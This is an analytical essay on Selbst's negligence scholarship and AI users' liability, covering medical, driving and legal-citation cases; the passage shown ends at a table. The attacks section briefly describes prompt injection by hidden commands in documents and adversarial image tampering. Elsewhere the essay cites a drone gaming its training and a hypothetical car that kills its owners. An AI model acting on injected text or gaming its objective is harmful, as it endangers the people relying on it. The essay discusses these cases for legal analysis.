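# Andrew Selbst's "Negligence and AI's Human Users" and the liability of those who deploy AI

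## The article and the legal rules it concerns

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), published in the Boston University Law Review, the legal scholar Andrew Selbst asked whether negligence law can still compensate people injured by someone acting on an AI system's advice. His examples come from medicine, investment advice, data security and partly automated driving. Selbst expects injured people to lose such cases regularly, even if AI makes injuries rarer overall, because courts find people negligent only where more care would have prevented the injury, and users of AI often cannot tell when the system has gone wrong. He doubts that judges can fix this without legislation.

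Selbst is a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, where he has taught torts, the law of when one person must pay for injuring another. *Andrew Selbst CV* lists degrees in physics and electrical engineering and three years of circuit design before law school. He began presenting the article in November 2017, so its examples are older than the chatbots that most people now associate with AI. A draft appeared in early 2020. According to VentureBeat's *When AI hurts people, who is held responsible?*, Selbst then updated the final version to include a criminal case from Arizona, where a grand jury had charged the backup driver of a partly automated Uber car with negligent homicide in the 2018 death of Elaine Herzberg.

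### What earlier writing had passed over

In 2020 most legal writing on AI and torts was about driverless cars. This focus made sense because tort law deals mainly with physical injury, which cars can easily cause. Selbst found two themes in this work. Many scholars expected liability for crashes to move from drivers to manufacturers, because a car that drives itself leaves no driver to be negligent, and they debated how well product liability law would work in these cases. Others worried that the prospect of damages would keep a life-saving invention off the road. Neither theme requires analyzing negligence, and the people who use AI hardly appear in either.

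The most detailed discussion Selbst could find of a careless driver in an automated car was a short passage by the legal scholar Patrick Hubbard. Hubbard thought reasonable care would require the driver to know when the system was malfunctioning and, to some extent, how to respond. Selbst goes on to question whether a user can know this.

Selbst acknowledges some exceptions. Weston Kowert's *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (2017) concerned the negligence of software developers. Kowert thought plaintiffs would sue developers because developers have the most money. A small medical literature dealt with doctors who use AI, but only as a malpractice problem. Selbst wanted an account that would cover users in general.

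Later scholarship has not obviously supplied one. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observes that work on AI liability still deals mostly with specialised systems, such as those in self-driving cars and medical devices, and has been largely hostile to negligence. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, but as a rule for the companies that build and release general-purpose models. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, also focuses on developers, and says of users in a single sentence that, by extension, the law would hold them at fault for carelessly using systems that others have trained.

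### Negligence in one medical case

Suppose a woman shows a hospital doctor a mole on her back. The hospital has a tool, bought from a software company, that classifies photographs of moles. The doctor takes a photograph, the tool classifies the mole as benign, and the doctor sends her home. But the mole is a melanoma, and by the time another doctor finds it, the cancer has spread.

If she sues the doctor for negligence, she has to prove the usual elements, which Choi lists as duty, breach, factual and proximate cause, and injury. She must show that her claim is more likely true than not. Duty is easy to prove, since doctors owe their patients care whether or not software is involved. Injury is also easy to prove, although she would have had no claim if the mole had turned out to be harmless, even if the doctor had been just as careless.

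Causation has two parts. Factual cause requires that the patient would have escaped the harm if the doctor had acted properly, for instance by ordering a biopsy. If the cancer was so aggressive that an earlier diagnosis would have made no difference, the claim fails. Proximate cause excludes harm that is too remote or unforeseeable for the defendant to be held liable. Foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person could have anticipated the harm, matters at several stages of a negligence claim. Here it favours the patient, because an untreated cancer is a foreseeable result of misreading a mole. Selbst accepts that when a diagnostic AI fails, the injury is of the same kind as those that follow from any misdiagnosis.

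That leaves breach, which is whether the doctor fell below the required standard of care. The ordinary standard is how a reasonable person would act. It is objective, so a newly licensed teenager and a professional racing driver are held to the same standard on the road. For doctors, Choi explains, courts instead ask whether the defendant departed from an established custom of medical practice. Under either standard, the patient has to show that a competent doctor would have distrusted the tool's reading or looked further before accepting it. Selbst places most of the difficulties that AI creates under breach, because duties already exist in medicine, finance and driving, and AI changes how people make the decisions those duties cover. He does not think his argument depends on which standard of care a court uses.

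### Who else might pay

The patient may prefer to sue the hospital. Vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, liable for a wrong committed by another, typically an employee acting within the job. The hospital must then pay for the doctor's negligence even if it did nothing wrong itself. H2O's *Vicarious Liability*, a chapter of an open-access legal casebook, explains that the defendant's liability comes from its relationship with the person who did the harm rather than, as is usual, from its own breach of a duty of care.

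To hold the employer liable, the patient must prove everything she would have had to prove against the doctor, and also that the doctor was an employee acting within the scope of employment. Geistfeld (2024), in *Reformulating Vicarious Liability in Terms of Basic Tort Doctrine*, shows that when deciding scope, most American courts look to the employee's motive and will not hold an employer liable for acts done for purely personal reasons, which is why victims of sexual assault at work so often fail to recover from the employer. A doctor examining a mole in the clinic raises no such problem. It may be less certain that the doctor is an employee, and the ordinary rule does not extend to independent contractors.

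The more important limit is that the employer's liability depends on a tort by the employee. If the doctor took proper care, the hospital cannot be vicariously liable, however badly the patient has suffered. Vicarious liability is strict for the employer, whose own care is no defence, but it still requires the doctor to have been at fault. Some courts, notably in California, treat employees' torts as a cost of doing business, but this only widens the range of employee torts for which the employer pays. Geistfeld points out that if "cost of doing business" were reason enough for liability, firms would have to pay for every injury they cause, even when no one was negligent, and tort law as a whole has never accepted that.

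A hospital can also be liable for its own negligence. A second casebook on H2O distinguishes an employer's liability for an employee's tort from its liability for carelessly selecting, training or supervising that employee. A claim that a hospital was careless in choosing a diagnostic tool, or in training staff to use it, would be of the second kind, and the patient would have to prove that the hospital itself was at fault.

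Products liability, the liability of makers and sellers for harm caused by defective products, would send the bill to the software company. The patient must prove that the tool was defective and that the defect caused her injury. American law recognises three kinds of defect, which Selbst sets out:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own blueprint, such as a bottle that explodes. The maker is liable however careful it was.
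- A design defect lies in the blueprint. Under one test the patient must point to a reasonable alternative design whose omission left the product not reasonably safe. Under another, the product must be more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.
- A warning defect is a missing warning that leaves the product unreasonably unsafe, for example if the company never said that the tool misreads photographs taken in poor light.

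The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes products liability as strict liability for commercial sellers. This traditional description fits manufacturing defects much better than design or warning defects. Choi notes that most of products liability now relies on ideas of reasonableness close to those in negligence, and that it remains unsettled whether AI counts as a "product" when teams of people continually manage it behind the scenes. The patient also faces the problem that one wrong reading does not prove a defect, because nobody expects a diagnostic tool to be right every time.

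Strict liability in the full sense is liability for harm without proof that anyone was careless. The patient would have to prove only that the tool's error caused her injury. A legislature could impose this liability on the hospital or the software company. A strictly liable hospital would pay even if the doctor had not been careless, a case that vicarious liability does not cover. Selbst thinks courts are unlikely to adopt strict liability for all AI errors. Choi's account supports his view, since it describes a general trend of courts moving from strict liability towards negligence rules, partly because they consider those rules fairer.

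### Tools and autonomous systems, users and deployers

The mole classifier is what Selbst calls decision-assistance AI, which makes a recommendation to a person who then decides or acts. An autonomous system acts on its own. He illustrates the difference with a drone that was being trained to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, its trainers switched it off and put it back in the middle, so it learned that the quickest way to the centre was to leave the circle. An autonomous drone would therefore fly out. If the same software only made recommendations to a person with a joystick, that person would see that the recommendation to leave the circle made no sense and would be to blame for following it.

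Cars can be either decision-assistance technology or autonomous robots, depending on how automated they are. On the scale that American regulators adopted, a driver must watch the road at Levels 1 and 2 and must take over from a Level 3 car when it has trouble. Level 4 cars need no driver in particular settings, such as highways, and Level 5 cars need none anywhere. Selbst treats partly automated cars as decision-assistance technology because a person still does some of the driving. In his view, only products liability matters if AI is a robot making decisions by itself, but negligence applies to the person using the AI if it is more like "a fancy calculator".

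It is better to apply the distinction between decision-assistance tools and agents to a particular use than to a piece of software. Ramakrishnan describes general-purpose models that can serve as chatbots or simple tools and, increasingly, as AI agents, which carry out a task through their own series of actions without a person approving each one. The same model is a decision-assistance tool when it drafts a treatment plan for a doctor to approve, and an agent when it orders the tests and books the appointments itself. Selbst's argument concerns the doctor in the first case.

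Questions about hospitals and other organisations also require distinguishing an AI system's user from its deployer. The user is the person who relies on the AI in a particular decision, here the doctor, and the deployer is the person or organisation that puts the system into use, here the hospital. A doctor in solo practice who buys the tool is both, and a fully autonomous system may have a deployer but no user. Selbst does not make this distinction. He writes of "users" and "operators", usually meaning an individual at the moment of decision, though at one point he refers to a hospital using a tool. Conclusions about deployers therefore require a further step of legal reasoning that the article does not provide.

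### Where Selbst starts

Selbst starts from the factual premise that AI today is primarily a tool and the normative premise that negligence law should ideally continue to hold people who use AI to reasonable care. The factual premise has become less accurate since 2020, now that agents do work that once needed a person at each step. But the argument still holds as long as people continue to make risky decisions with AI advice.

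The preference for keeping users responsible rests on a view of what tort law is for. Selbst concedes that if the only aim is to prevent accidents, it may make little practical difference whether the law relies on negligence, products liability, strict liability or insurance. The choice matters more to those who believe in corrective justice, the theory that whoever did the wrong should repair it. On that view, a shift to products liability is unattractive because doctors and drivers could shed their duties of care by "buying a fancier computer" and leaving the manufacturer to pay. When a driver cannot operate an ordinary car, nobody assumes the manufacturer is to blame.

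This is a good objection to a rule that replaces the user's liability with the maker's, but it has much less force against a rule that adds the maker's liability to the user's. If a patient can sue both the doctor and the software company, the doctor still has the same duty as before.

Selbst identifies four complications for negligence: users cannot predict or account for AI errors, working with machines exposes the limits of human attention and abilities, AI brings new software vulnerabilities into decisions that did not previously involve software, and AI errors may fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

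Selbst mentions vicarious liability only twice, both times in passing, and does not ask whether a hospital must pay when its doctor relies on a mistaken AI. On page 1326 he lists remedies that other scholars had proposed for accidents involving autonomous vehicles. One is to apply *respondeat superior*, the traditional Latin name for an employer's vicarious liability, to autonomous robots. He cites a 2011 book by Samir Chopra and Laurence White for this proposal (footnote 37) but neither adopts nor discusses it. On page 1349 he uses vicarious liability as an example of the "pockets" of strict liability already within negligence law, where a defendant must pay even though no care it was capable of would have prevented the injury. It is an example because the employer pays without being able to control directly how much care its employees take. A year after Selbst's article, Schweikart (2021)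 included vicarious liability in a survey of the doctrines that might govern medical AI, along with malpractice, products liability and informed consent.

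## The argument that undetectable errors defeat negligence claims

Selbst's argument that people who use AI will often escape liability for its errors has five steps:

1. A person breaches a duty of care only if greater care on her part could have prevented the harm.
2. Many decision-assistance tools are valuable because they find patterns that people cannot find.
3. People who use these tools therefore often cannot recognise an error in time.
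4. If it was reasonable to adopt the tool, it is not careless to miss an error that no person could have noticed.
5. For such errors, courts must therefore hold the user liable every time or never.

On page 1346 Selbst describes the resulting choice as "strict liability or no liability with no in-between". Since he thinks courts will not accept strict liability for every AI error, he expects the injured person to go uncompensated. He acknowledges that the argument assumes using the tool was reasonable, so a doctor who relies on untested software can still be negligent. He also says users must catch obvious errors.

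### Which outputs a person can check

Step 3 is true of only some tools. The vision system in an automated car labels things as dogs, buses or crosswalks, and anyone looking at the same scene can see whether the label is right. Selbst thinks this kind of task is unusual and that most machine learning works more like a spam filter. A person would sort junk email by topic, such as phishing or Viagra sales, whereas the filter weighs how often particular words appear across millions of examples. Seeing which words counted most would not help the person much in judging whether the filter was right.

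His clearest example of an uncheckable output comes from data security. Some security software learns a network's normal traffic patterns and flags departures from them. No one has an independent definition of normal traffic to compare with the software's. If an intruder was already inside the network while the software was learning, the software classifies the intruder's activity as normal, and the technician using it has no way to see this.

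Personalised treatment poses a different problem, because no one can find out how the same patient would have done on another treatment. If a tool recommends an unusual drug for one patient and she gets worse, she might have done worse still on the standard drug. General statistics do not help either, because the recommendation was based on how this patient differed from the average. With an ordinary diagnosis, it does eventually become clear whether the diagnosis was right, but often only because the patient has been harmed.

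The mole classifier falls between these examples. Dermatologists judge moles by eye, and a biopsy can settle the matter, so a doctor can check the tool's answer if she is willing to take the extra step. Selbst sorts AI by whether it imitates human abilities or exceeds them. For breach, it seems more useful to ask what independent check the user had and how burdensome it would have been.

### Foreseeable harm and unforeseeable errors

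Selbst rejects the usual version of the claim, made by many writers, that AI defeats liability because nobody can predict what it will do. Courts ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the category of harm, the risk or the person harmed, depending on the element of negligence at issue. He finds that all of these remain foreseeable with decision-assistance tools.

He illustrates the point with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its move 37 in the second game was so strange that one expert took it for a mistake, though it was excellent. Nobody could have predicted the move, but it was still a move in a game of Go. Phoning in a bomb threat to avoid losing would have been unpredictable in a different sense.

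The legal scholar Ryan Calo imagines a case closer to the bomb threat. A manufacturer gives a hybrid car the goal of saving fuel and some freedom to experiment. The software learns that the car runs more efficiently if it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs the petrol engine overnight in the garage, and the carbon monoxide kills the household. The designers had foreseen crashes and empty tanks, but not poisoning. Selbst considers such a case unrealistic for single-purpose software, whose failures cause familiar kinds of injury, though he allows that this could change as AI becomes more general and autonomous.

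The risk is also foreseeable, because a person in control, such as the drone operator with the joystick, should ignore a suggestion that makes no sense. The people at risk are the same patients and families as before.

A known error rate strengthens the case for foreseeability, since a hospital that knows its tool misreads one scan in twenty should expect more misreadings. Selbst concedes that this knowledge may be enough to make the errors foreseeable under current doctrine. He still calls them functionally unforeseeable, because a doctor who does not know which scans are wrong is poorly placed to prevent the harm.

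The label is confusing and unnecessary, since foreseeability is not part of any of the argument's five steps. The injured patient cannot show that the doctor could have avoided the error, so a court could find no breach even if it accepted that the harm was foreseeable.

### The hospital example

On pages 1373–74, Selbst imagines a hospital that misdiagnoses 10% of its cancer screenings and an AI tool that would cut the rate to 5%. In 1,000 screenings, misdiagnoses would fall from 100 to 50. Because machines and people make different mistakes, he expects almost none of the 50 to be among the original 100. If there were no overlap, the tool would spare 100 patients and harm 50 whom doctors alone would have diagnosed correctly. He says these new victims will have no recourse.

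Selbst does not say how many of the original 100 could have recovered damages, and the comparison depends on that number. The table uses his claim that none of the later 50 can recover damages. It adds two assumptions that he does not make: that every misdiagnosis causes an injury, and that either 30 or 60 of the original 100 could have proved that a doctor was careless.

| Original patients able to prove carelessness | Recover before the tool | Uncompensated before | Recover after the tool | Uncompensated after |
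|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | 30 | 70 | 0 | 50 |
| 60 of 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 50 |

Compensation disappears in both rows, as Selbst predicts. But the number of people who are injured and uncompensated rises only if more than half of the original 100 could have won their claims. If 30 could have, the tool reduces both the number injured and the number uncompensated. His objection must then rest on fairness to the 50, who are worse off than they would have been without the tool and cannot recover from anyone for negligence. This fits his stated concern with redress for individuals.

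The assumption that the 50 are different people also affects causation. If unaided doctors would have diagnosed them correctly, each can say that relying on the tool caused her injury, and she has only breach left to prove. If the tool fails on the same hard cases that doctors misdiagnose, factual cause is in doubt as well.

### Relying on AI as ordinary risk-taking

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that existing liability law needs refinement for AI but no overhaul. He thinks scholars who see a foreseeability problem, including Selbst, overstate how exceptional AI is. He points out that negligence requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable, and that with current AI it is. Selbst says the same, so this point does not count against him.

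Herbosch's more important point is that relying on AI means taking a risk, and courts have always judged whether risks were reasonable. A doctor can lose a patient without being negligent if the risk she took was acceptable, and she takes a risk each time she follows a tool she knows is sometimes wrong. Herbosch judges that risk by the test associated with Judge Learned Hand, under which it is careless to omit a precaution whose burden is smaller than the harm it could be expected to prevent.

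Applying this test to the hospital weakens step 5. Suppose, for illustration, that a second doctor who has not seen the tool's answer would catch 30 of its 50 errors, and that each error costs a patient $200,000. Second readings for all 1,000 patients would prevent $6 million of harm, or $6,000 per patient. If a second reading costs $300, the hospital is careless not to provide one, even though nobody could have known which 50 answers were wrong. A patient could then recover for the missing precaution. If the hospital did provide second readings, patients whose cancers both readings missed would recover nothing. Selbst thinks this kind of in-between result is unavailable. Such a rule would probably bind the hospital more than the individual doctor. It also requires a second method that works, and there may be none for the security software that learned from a compromised network.

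Selbst and Herbosch agree that when nobody can check individual outputs, the focus shifts to the decision to use the tool. Selbst treats that decision as already made by the time the user faces a particular case, while Herbosch includes the decision to keep using it. Herbosch is more persuasive here, because a doctor can learn from earlier mistakes and decides with each new patient whether to rely on the tool. If colleagues have reported that it misses melanomas on dark skin, she could be careless to keep relying on it for such patients.

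But this helps only patients whose injuries fit a known pattern. If a well-tested tool errs 5% of the time and no one has found a pattern in its errors, continuing to rely on it is reasonable, and an injured patient loses the claim. Herbosch would call this the ordinary result when someone takes a reasonable risk. Selbst accepts that negligence law has always left some accidents uncompensated, but he worries that such cases will become the rule. They therefore disagree largely about how common these errors will be, which doctrine alone cannot settle.

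Herbosch also discusses a doctor who uses a fairly simple classification tool after being fully informed of its limitations. He thinks courts should judge her reliance on it so strictly that her liability approaches strict liability. He acknowledges that current law does not go this far, because the Hand test limits the precautions anyone must take. His proposal would compensate patients, but by choosing one side of the dilemma that Selbst describes.

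He is less optimistic about causation. Even if the doctor should not have relied on the tool, she might have made the same mistake without it. Some courts deal with similar uncertainty in malpractice cases through the loss-of-chance doctrine, which compensates a patient for a reduced probability of recovery. Herbosch would extend this approach to AI, but notes that courts seldom apply it outside medicine.

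### Invented legal citations

Cases in which lawyers filed AI-invented citations show how much a user's fault depends on the effort needed to check the output. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyers for a passenger injured on a flight filed a brief that cited six judicial opinions invented by ChatGPT. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a federal judge in Colorado found nearly thirty defective citations in one brief. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) reviews these and similar cases. Several of the lawyers said they had not known that an AI system could make up a case. Guidance from the American Bar Association and state bars has since weakened that defence.

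The text of these briefs was as unpredictable as any diagnosis, but the lawyers could easily have caught the false citations by looking up every case. They did not need to know how the model worked or which citations to suspect. Step 3 therefore fails here, although the same technology can produce errors that are very hard to catch when a doctor asks it about an unusual set of symptoms.

These cases concern court sanctions, not damages for negligence. The judge in *Mata* imposed sanctions because the lawyers acted in bad faith, including by vouching for the false cases after the court had questioned them. In *United States v. Cohen*, where no one established bad faith, the court declined to impose sanctions. A client who sued for malpractice would also have to prove that the false citations caused a loss. But Restrepo and colleagues reasonably conclude that a lawyer's existing duties cover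 the failure to check, and that unverified citations are evidence of breach when they harm a client.

They also offer a mathematical model in which a much simplified language model produces correct legal analysis for a while, then switches to a fabricated case. If real systems behave like this, checking the first few citations would not establish that the later ones are real. This simplified model has one component, while commercial systems have many, and the researchers assigned simplified numbers as its inputs, so it cannot predict when a real system will fail. As they say, courts do not need the mathematical model to hold lawyers responsible.

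### What interpretability can and cannot fix

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how an AI system reached its output. If doctors could see a tool's reasoning, they might catch more of its errors. Selbst discusses a study by the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues of a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Because the researchers had built the model to be interpretable, they could see that it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others.

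Patients with asthma did die less often, probably because they noticed breathing trouble sooner and received emergency treatment once in hospital. But using the prediction to decide who needed care would have been dangerous, because a hospital that sent asthma patients home as low-risk would have withdrawn the treatment that was keeping them alive.

Any doctor who saw that asthma was lowering a patient's risk score would know something was wrong, and Selbst thinks that failing to overrule the model could then be malpractice. He also considers a model that links pneumonia to skin cancer. Doctors would see that link just as clearly but have no idea whether to believe it. Interpretability shows what a model relies on, but a doctor can use that information only if she already knows enough to judge it. Selbst expects links that doctors cannot judge to be common, because the tools are valuable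 largely for finding relationships that experts have missed.

Selbst has the same reservation about counterfactual explanations, which identify changes to a patient's data that would have altered the result. They can help a doctor understand an output, but they rest on hidden assumptions, for example that a change in the data corresponds to something a person could change.

### Whether clinicians catch wrong advice

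Since 2020, experiments have measured how often doctors notice that an AI system is wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and short descriptions. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with advice from the older model GPT-4. The advice took one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

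When the plain diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer in 25% to 31% of cases. Some might have made the same mistake without help, so the true effect of the advice may be smaller. Radiologists have years of training in reading scans, and they usually rejected the wrong answer. But with the ranked list, 63% to 80% of their answers matched the list's mistaken first choice.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate overall, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those working alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help doctors find and correct the model's errors, but their figures only weakly support this. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw a plain answer. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases against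 75%, which may explain some of the gain. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured step-by-step reasoning, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format.

Other research gives reason to doubt that explanations solve the problem. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that a model's misleading answers often failed to improve physicians' diagnoses or made them worse, and that showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce this effect. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that explanations do not consistently reduce overreliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also finds that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check.

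Training does not remove the problem either. The 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* studied doctors who had just learned about AI's weaknesses. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. One randomly chosen group received advice containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the errors appeared in three of the six cases and that this group's average accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for physicians given error-free advice.

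An experiment with mammograms shows that doctors can also miss errors they are able to see. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The review warns against applying these figures directly to practice, since the system was simulated.

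These radiologists had the scans and the training to read them. Their mistakes look more like misplaced trust than Selbst's undetectable errors, and courts may be readier to treat misplaced trust as careless. A doctor could respond that most of her colleagues would have made the same mistake. That would not settle the matter under the ordinary standard of care, because the reasonable person is not the average person, as Rane (2024) points out in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*. A reasonable driver would not text at the wheel, even if the average driver sometimes does. The doctor's response would be stronger where courts judge doctors by professional custom.

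The law also cannot simply require doctors to be more suspicious, because rejecting good advice harms patients too. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. Physicians with access therefore gained little from a tool that performed well by itself, and a liability rule that punished them only for following bad advice would give them another reason to ignore good advice.

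## Attention limits, software attacks, unequal errors and the courts' ability to adapt

Some AI errors that are easy to recognise still injure people because the person who could catch them is not paying attention. Selbst treats this as a separate problem from errors that nobody can detect. A driver who looks up will see that the car is heading for a pedestrian, but people are bad at watching a machine when they rarely have to intervene.

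### Watching a machine and taking over

The driver of a Level 3 car may have nothing to do for an hour and then have only seconds to take over, which is known as the handoff problem. Selbst calls Level 3 the most dangerous level of automation and notes that some manufacturers planned to skip it.

Airline pilots have faced this problem for longer. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, cites research showing that pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases and that their skills weaken when software does most of the flying. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot could not work without them, and two relatively young pilots suddenly had to fly the plane themselves. The plane began to stall. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but one of the two kept raising it. The plane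 hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

Hospital staff often get too many warnings. Software that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug interactions can warn so often that doctors stop reading the warnings, a problem known as alert fatigue. Michael Greenberg and Susan Ridgely, whom Selbst quotes, point out that the software also records every warning a doctor ignored, which may increase her malpractice risk. At Duke University's hospitals, an early system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, showed its pop-up more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications.

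Selbst sees two ways for courts to respond. They could hold users to the extraordinary alertness that the task requires, much as they traditionally held railways and other carriers to the highest practicable care for their passengers. Drivers and doctors would then be liable for lapses that most people in their position would also have had, and Selbst expects that fewer people would use the technology. Alternatively, courts could require only the attention that an ordinary driver or doctor can sustain, which would leave more victims without compensation.

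Selbst thinks either approach is defensible. Negligence law has always been hard on brief lapses. A driver who glances away for a second and hits a cyclist is liable, although every driver glances away sometimes. People tolerate this harshness because such cases are exceptions. Selbst worries that in a Level 3 car, failures of attention could become the main cause of accidents.

Elish calls the unfairness of the stricter approach a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. The rules for certifying autopilots help explain how this happens. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. So when a crash results from a bad handoff, the software has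 met its standard and only the pilot can have failed.

Elish writes about public blame more than legal liability, and she does not think every accident fits the pattern. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, for example, the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and by the time the story became public, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

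Regulators may be creating more of these positions. Htin observes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that they have responded to opaque AI by instinctively requiring a person to supervise it. *Humans Outside the Loop* instead proposes a regulatory scheme that would shift liability from the people supervising AI towards those whose earlier choices shaped it.

### The Uber and Tesla cases

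Selbst thought the criminal charge against Uber's backup driver pointed towards moral crumple zones. The test car's software had failed to recognise Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking, which, according to Elish, would probably have stopped the car in time. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was not watching the road. Fox News' *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty* reports that, according to the authorities, she was streaming a show on her phone.

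In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence than the original charge of negligent homicide, and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Federal crash investigators had named Vasquez's inattention as the main cause, but Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* lists Uber's inadequate safety procedures and ineffective oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors.

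This looks like a moral crumple zone, because the person with the least control over the car's design was the only one to face charges. But we can learn little from the case about which standard of attention courts will choose, because someone watching a show at the wheel falls short of both. Since she pleaded guilty, no court had to decide how much attention the job required, and a criminal court would not have applied the ordinary civil standard anyway.

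In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a civil jury could divide the blame between the driver and Tesla. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone, and while he was bent down looking for it, the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was severely injured. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and, as Carscoops reports, that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers".

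In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) reports total compensatory damages of $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, so he does not have to pay the share the jury assigned him.

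Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The case then went to a federal appeals court. In a July brief, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to a Chinese technology news report, 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Tesla has meanwhile settled other fatal cases before trial. In September it settled one over a Tesla that hit a fire truck in California while on Autopilot, killing the Tesla's driver, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

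If the verdict stands, it suggests that courts have more options than Selbst's two. The jury held the inattentive driver mostly responsible and still made the manufacturer pay. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that the jurors decided Autopilot's design and rollout helped enable the driver's inattention, which is close to Elish's view of how such accidents happen. But the damages came from a claim against the manufacturer, so the case does not show that negligence law can deal with users. McGee, like Vasquez, was also careless by any standard. Neither court had to decide the difficult case of a driver who was watching the road and reacted a second too late.

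### Attacks on AI tools

A tool can also be wrong because someone has tampered with it. Researchers have shown that changing an image in ways a person wouldn't notice can change how an AI system classifies it. In one experiment, such changes made a medical system switch its diagnosis of a mole from benign to malignant. Selbst considers the more dangerous case, where an attack makes a malignant mole look benign to the software and the doctor sends the patient home.

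The doctor could not discover the attack by studying the photograph, because it would look normal to her. But she could still check the mole itself, as she could if the tool had made an ordinary mistake. A court could reasonably expect her to do so if the mole looked suspicious. Expecting her to test the software for tampering would be less reasonable, since that is a job for the hospital's technical staff or the vendor. She might also have a duty to act on a security warning or report a run of strange results.

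Selbst found little law to settle the question. The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, has done more than tort lawsuits to define reasonable data security. Its guidance lists precautions such as encryption, firewalls and regular software updates. An AI tool needs further protection, because an attacker can change its behaviour through the data it learns from or the images it receives, without stealing anything.

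In 2020 Selbst called these attacks primarily theoretical, but people now use them in practice. Language models can mistake text in a document for instructions from the user, and people have exploited this by hiding commands in web pages and emails. Some researchers have hidden them in academic papers to get favourable reviews from AI. A doctor who asks a model to summarise a referral letter could therefore receive a summary influenced by text she cannot see. She can protect herself by reading the letter, but then the summary saves her little time.

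### Unequal errors

Selbst's fourth complication concerns who gets hurt. He imagines a diagnostic tool that is much better than doctors at detecting a condition in men but only slightly better at detecting it in women. This is plausible because medical research has studied women less, and a tool trained on the resulting data can be less accurate for them. The manufacturer has tested only overall accuracy, so the doctor does not know about the difference.

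The table applies invented numbers to his example, starting with 1,000 men and 1,000 women who have the condition. It keeps Selbst's assumption that a reasonable doctor working alone would have diagnosed the condition, so every patient whose condition an unaided doctor misses has a good malpractice claim. It also assumes that a doctor who reasonably relies on the tool is not negligent when the tool errs.

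| | Doctors alone miss | Doctors with the tool miss | Valid claims before | Valid claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| Women | 150 | 145 | 150 | 0 |

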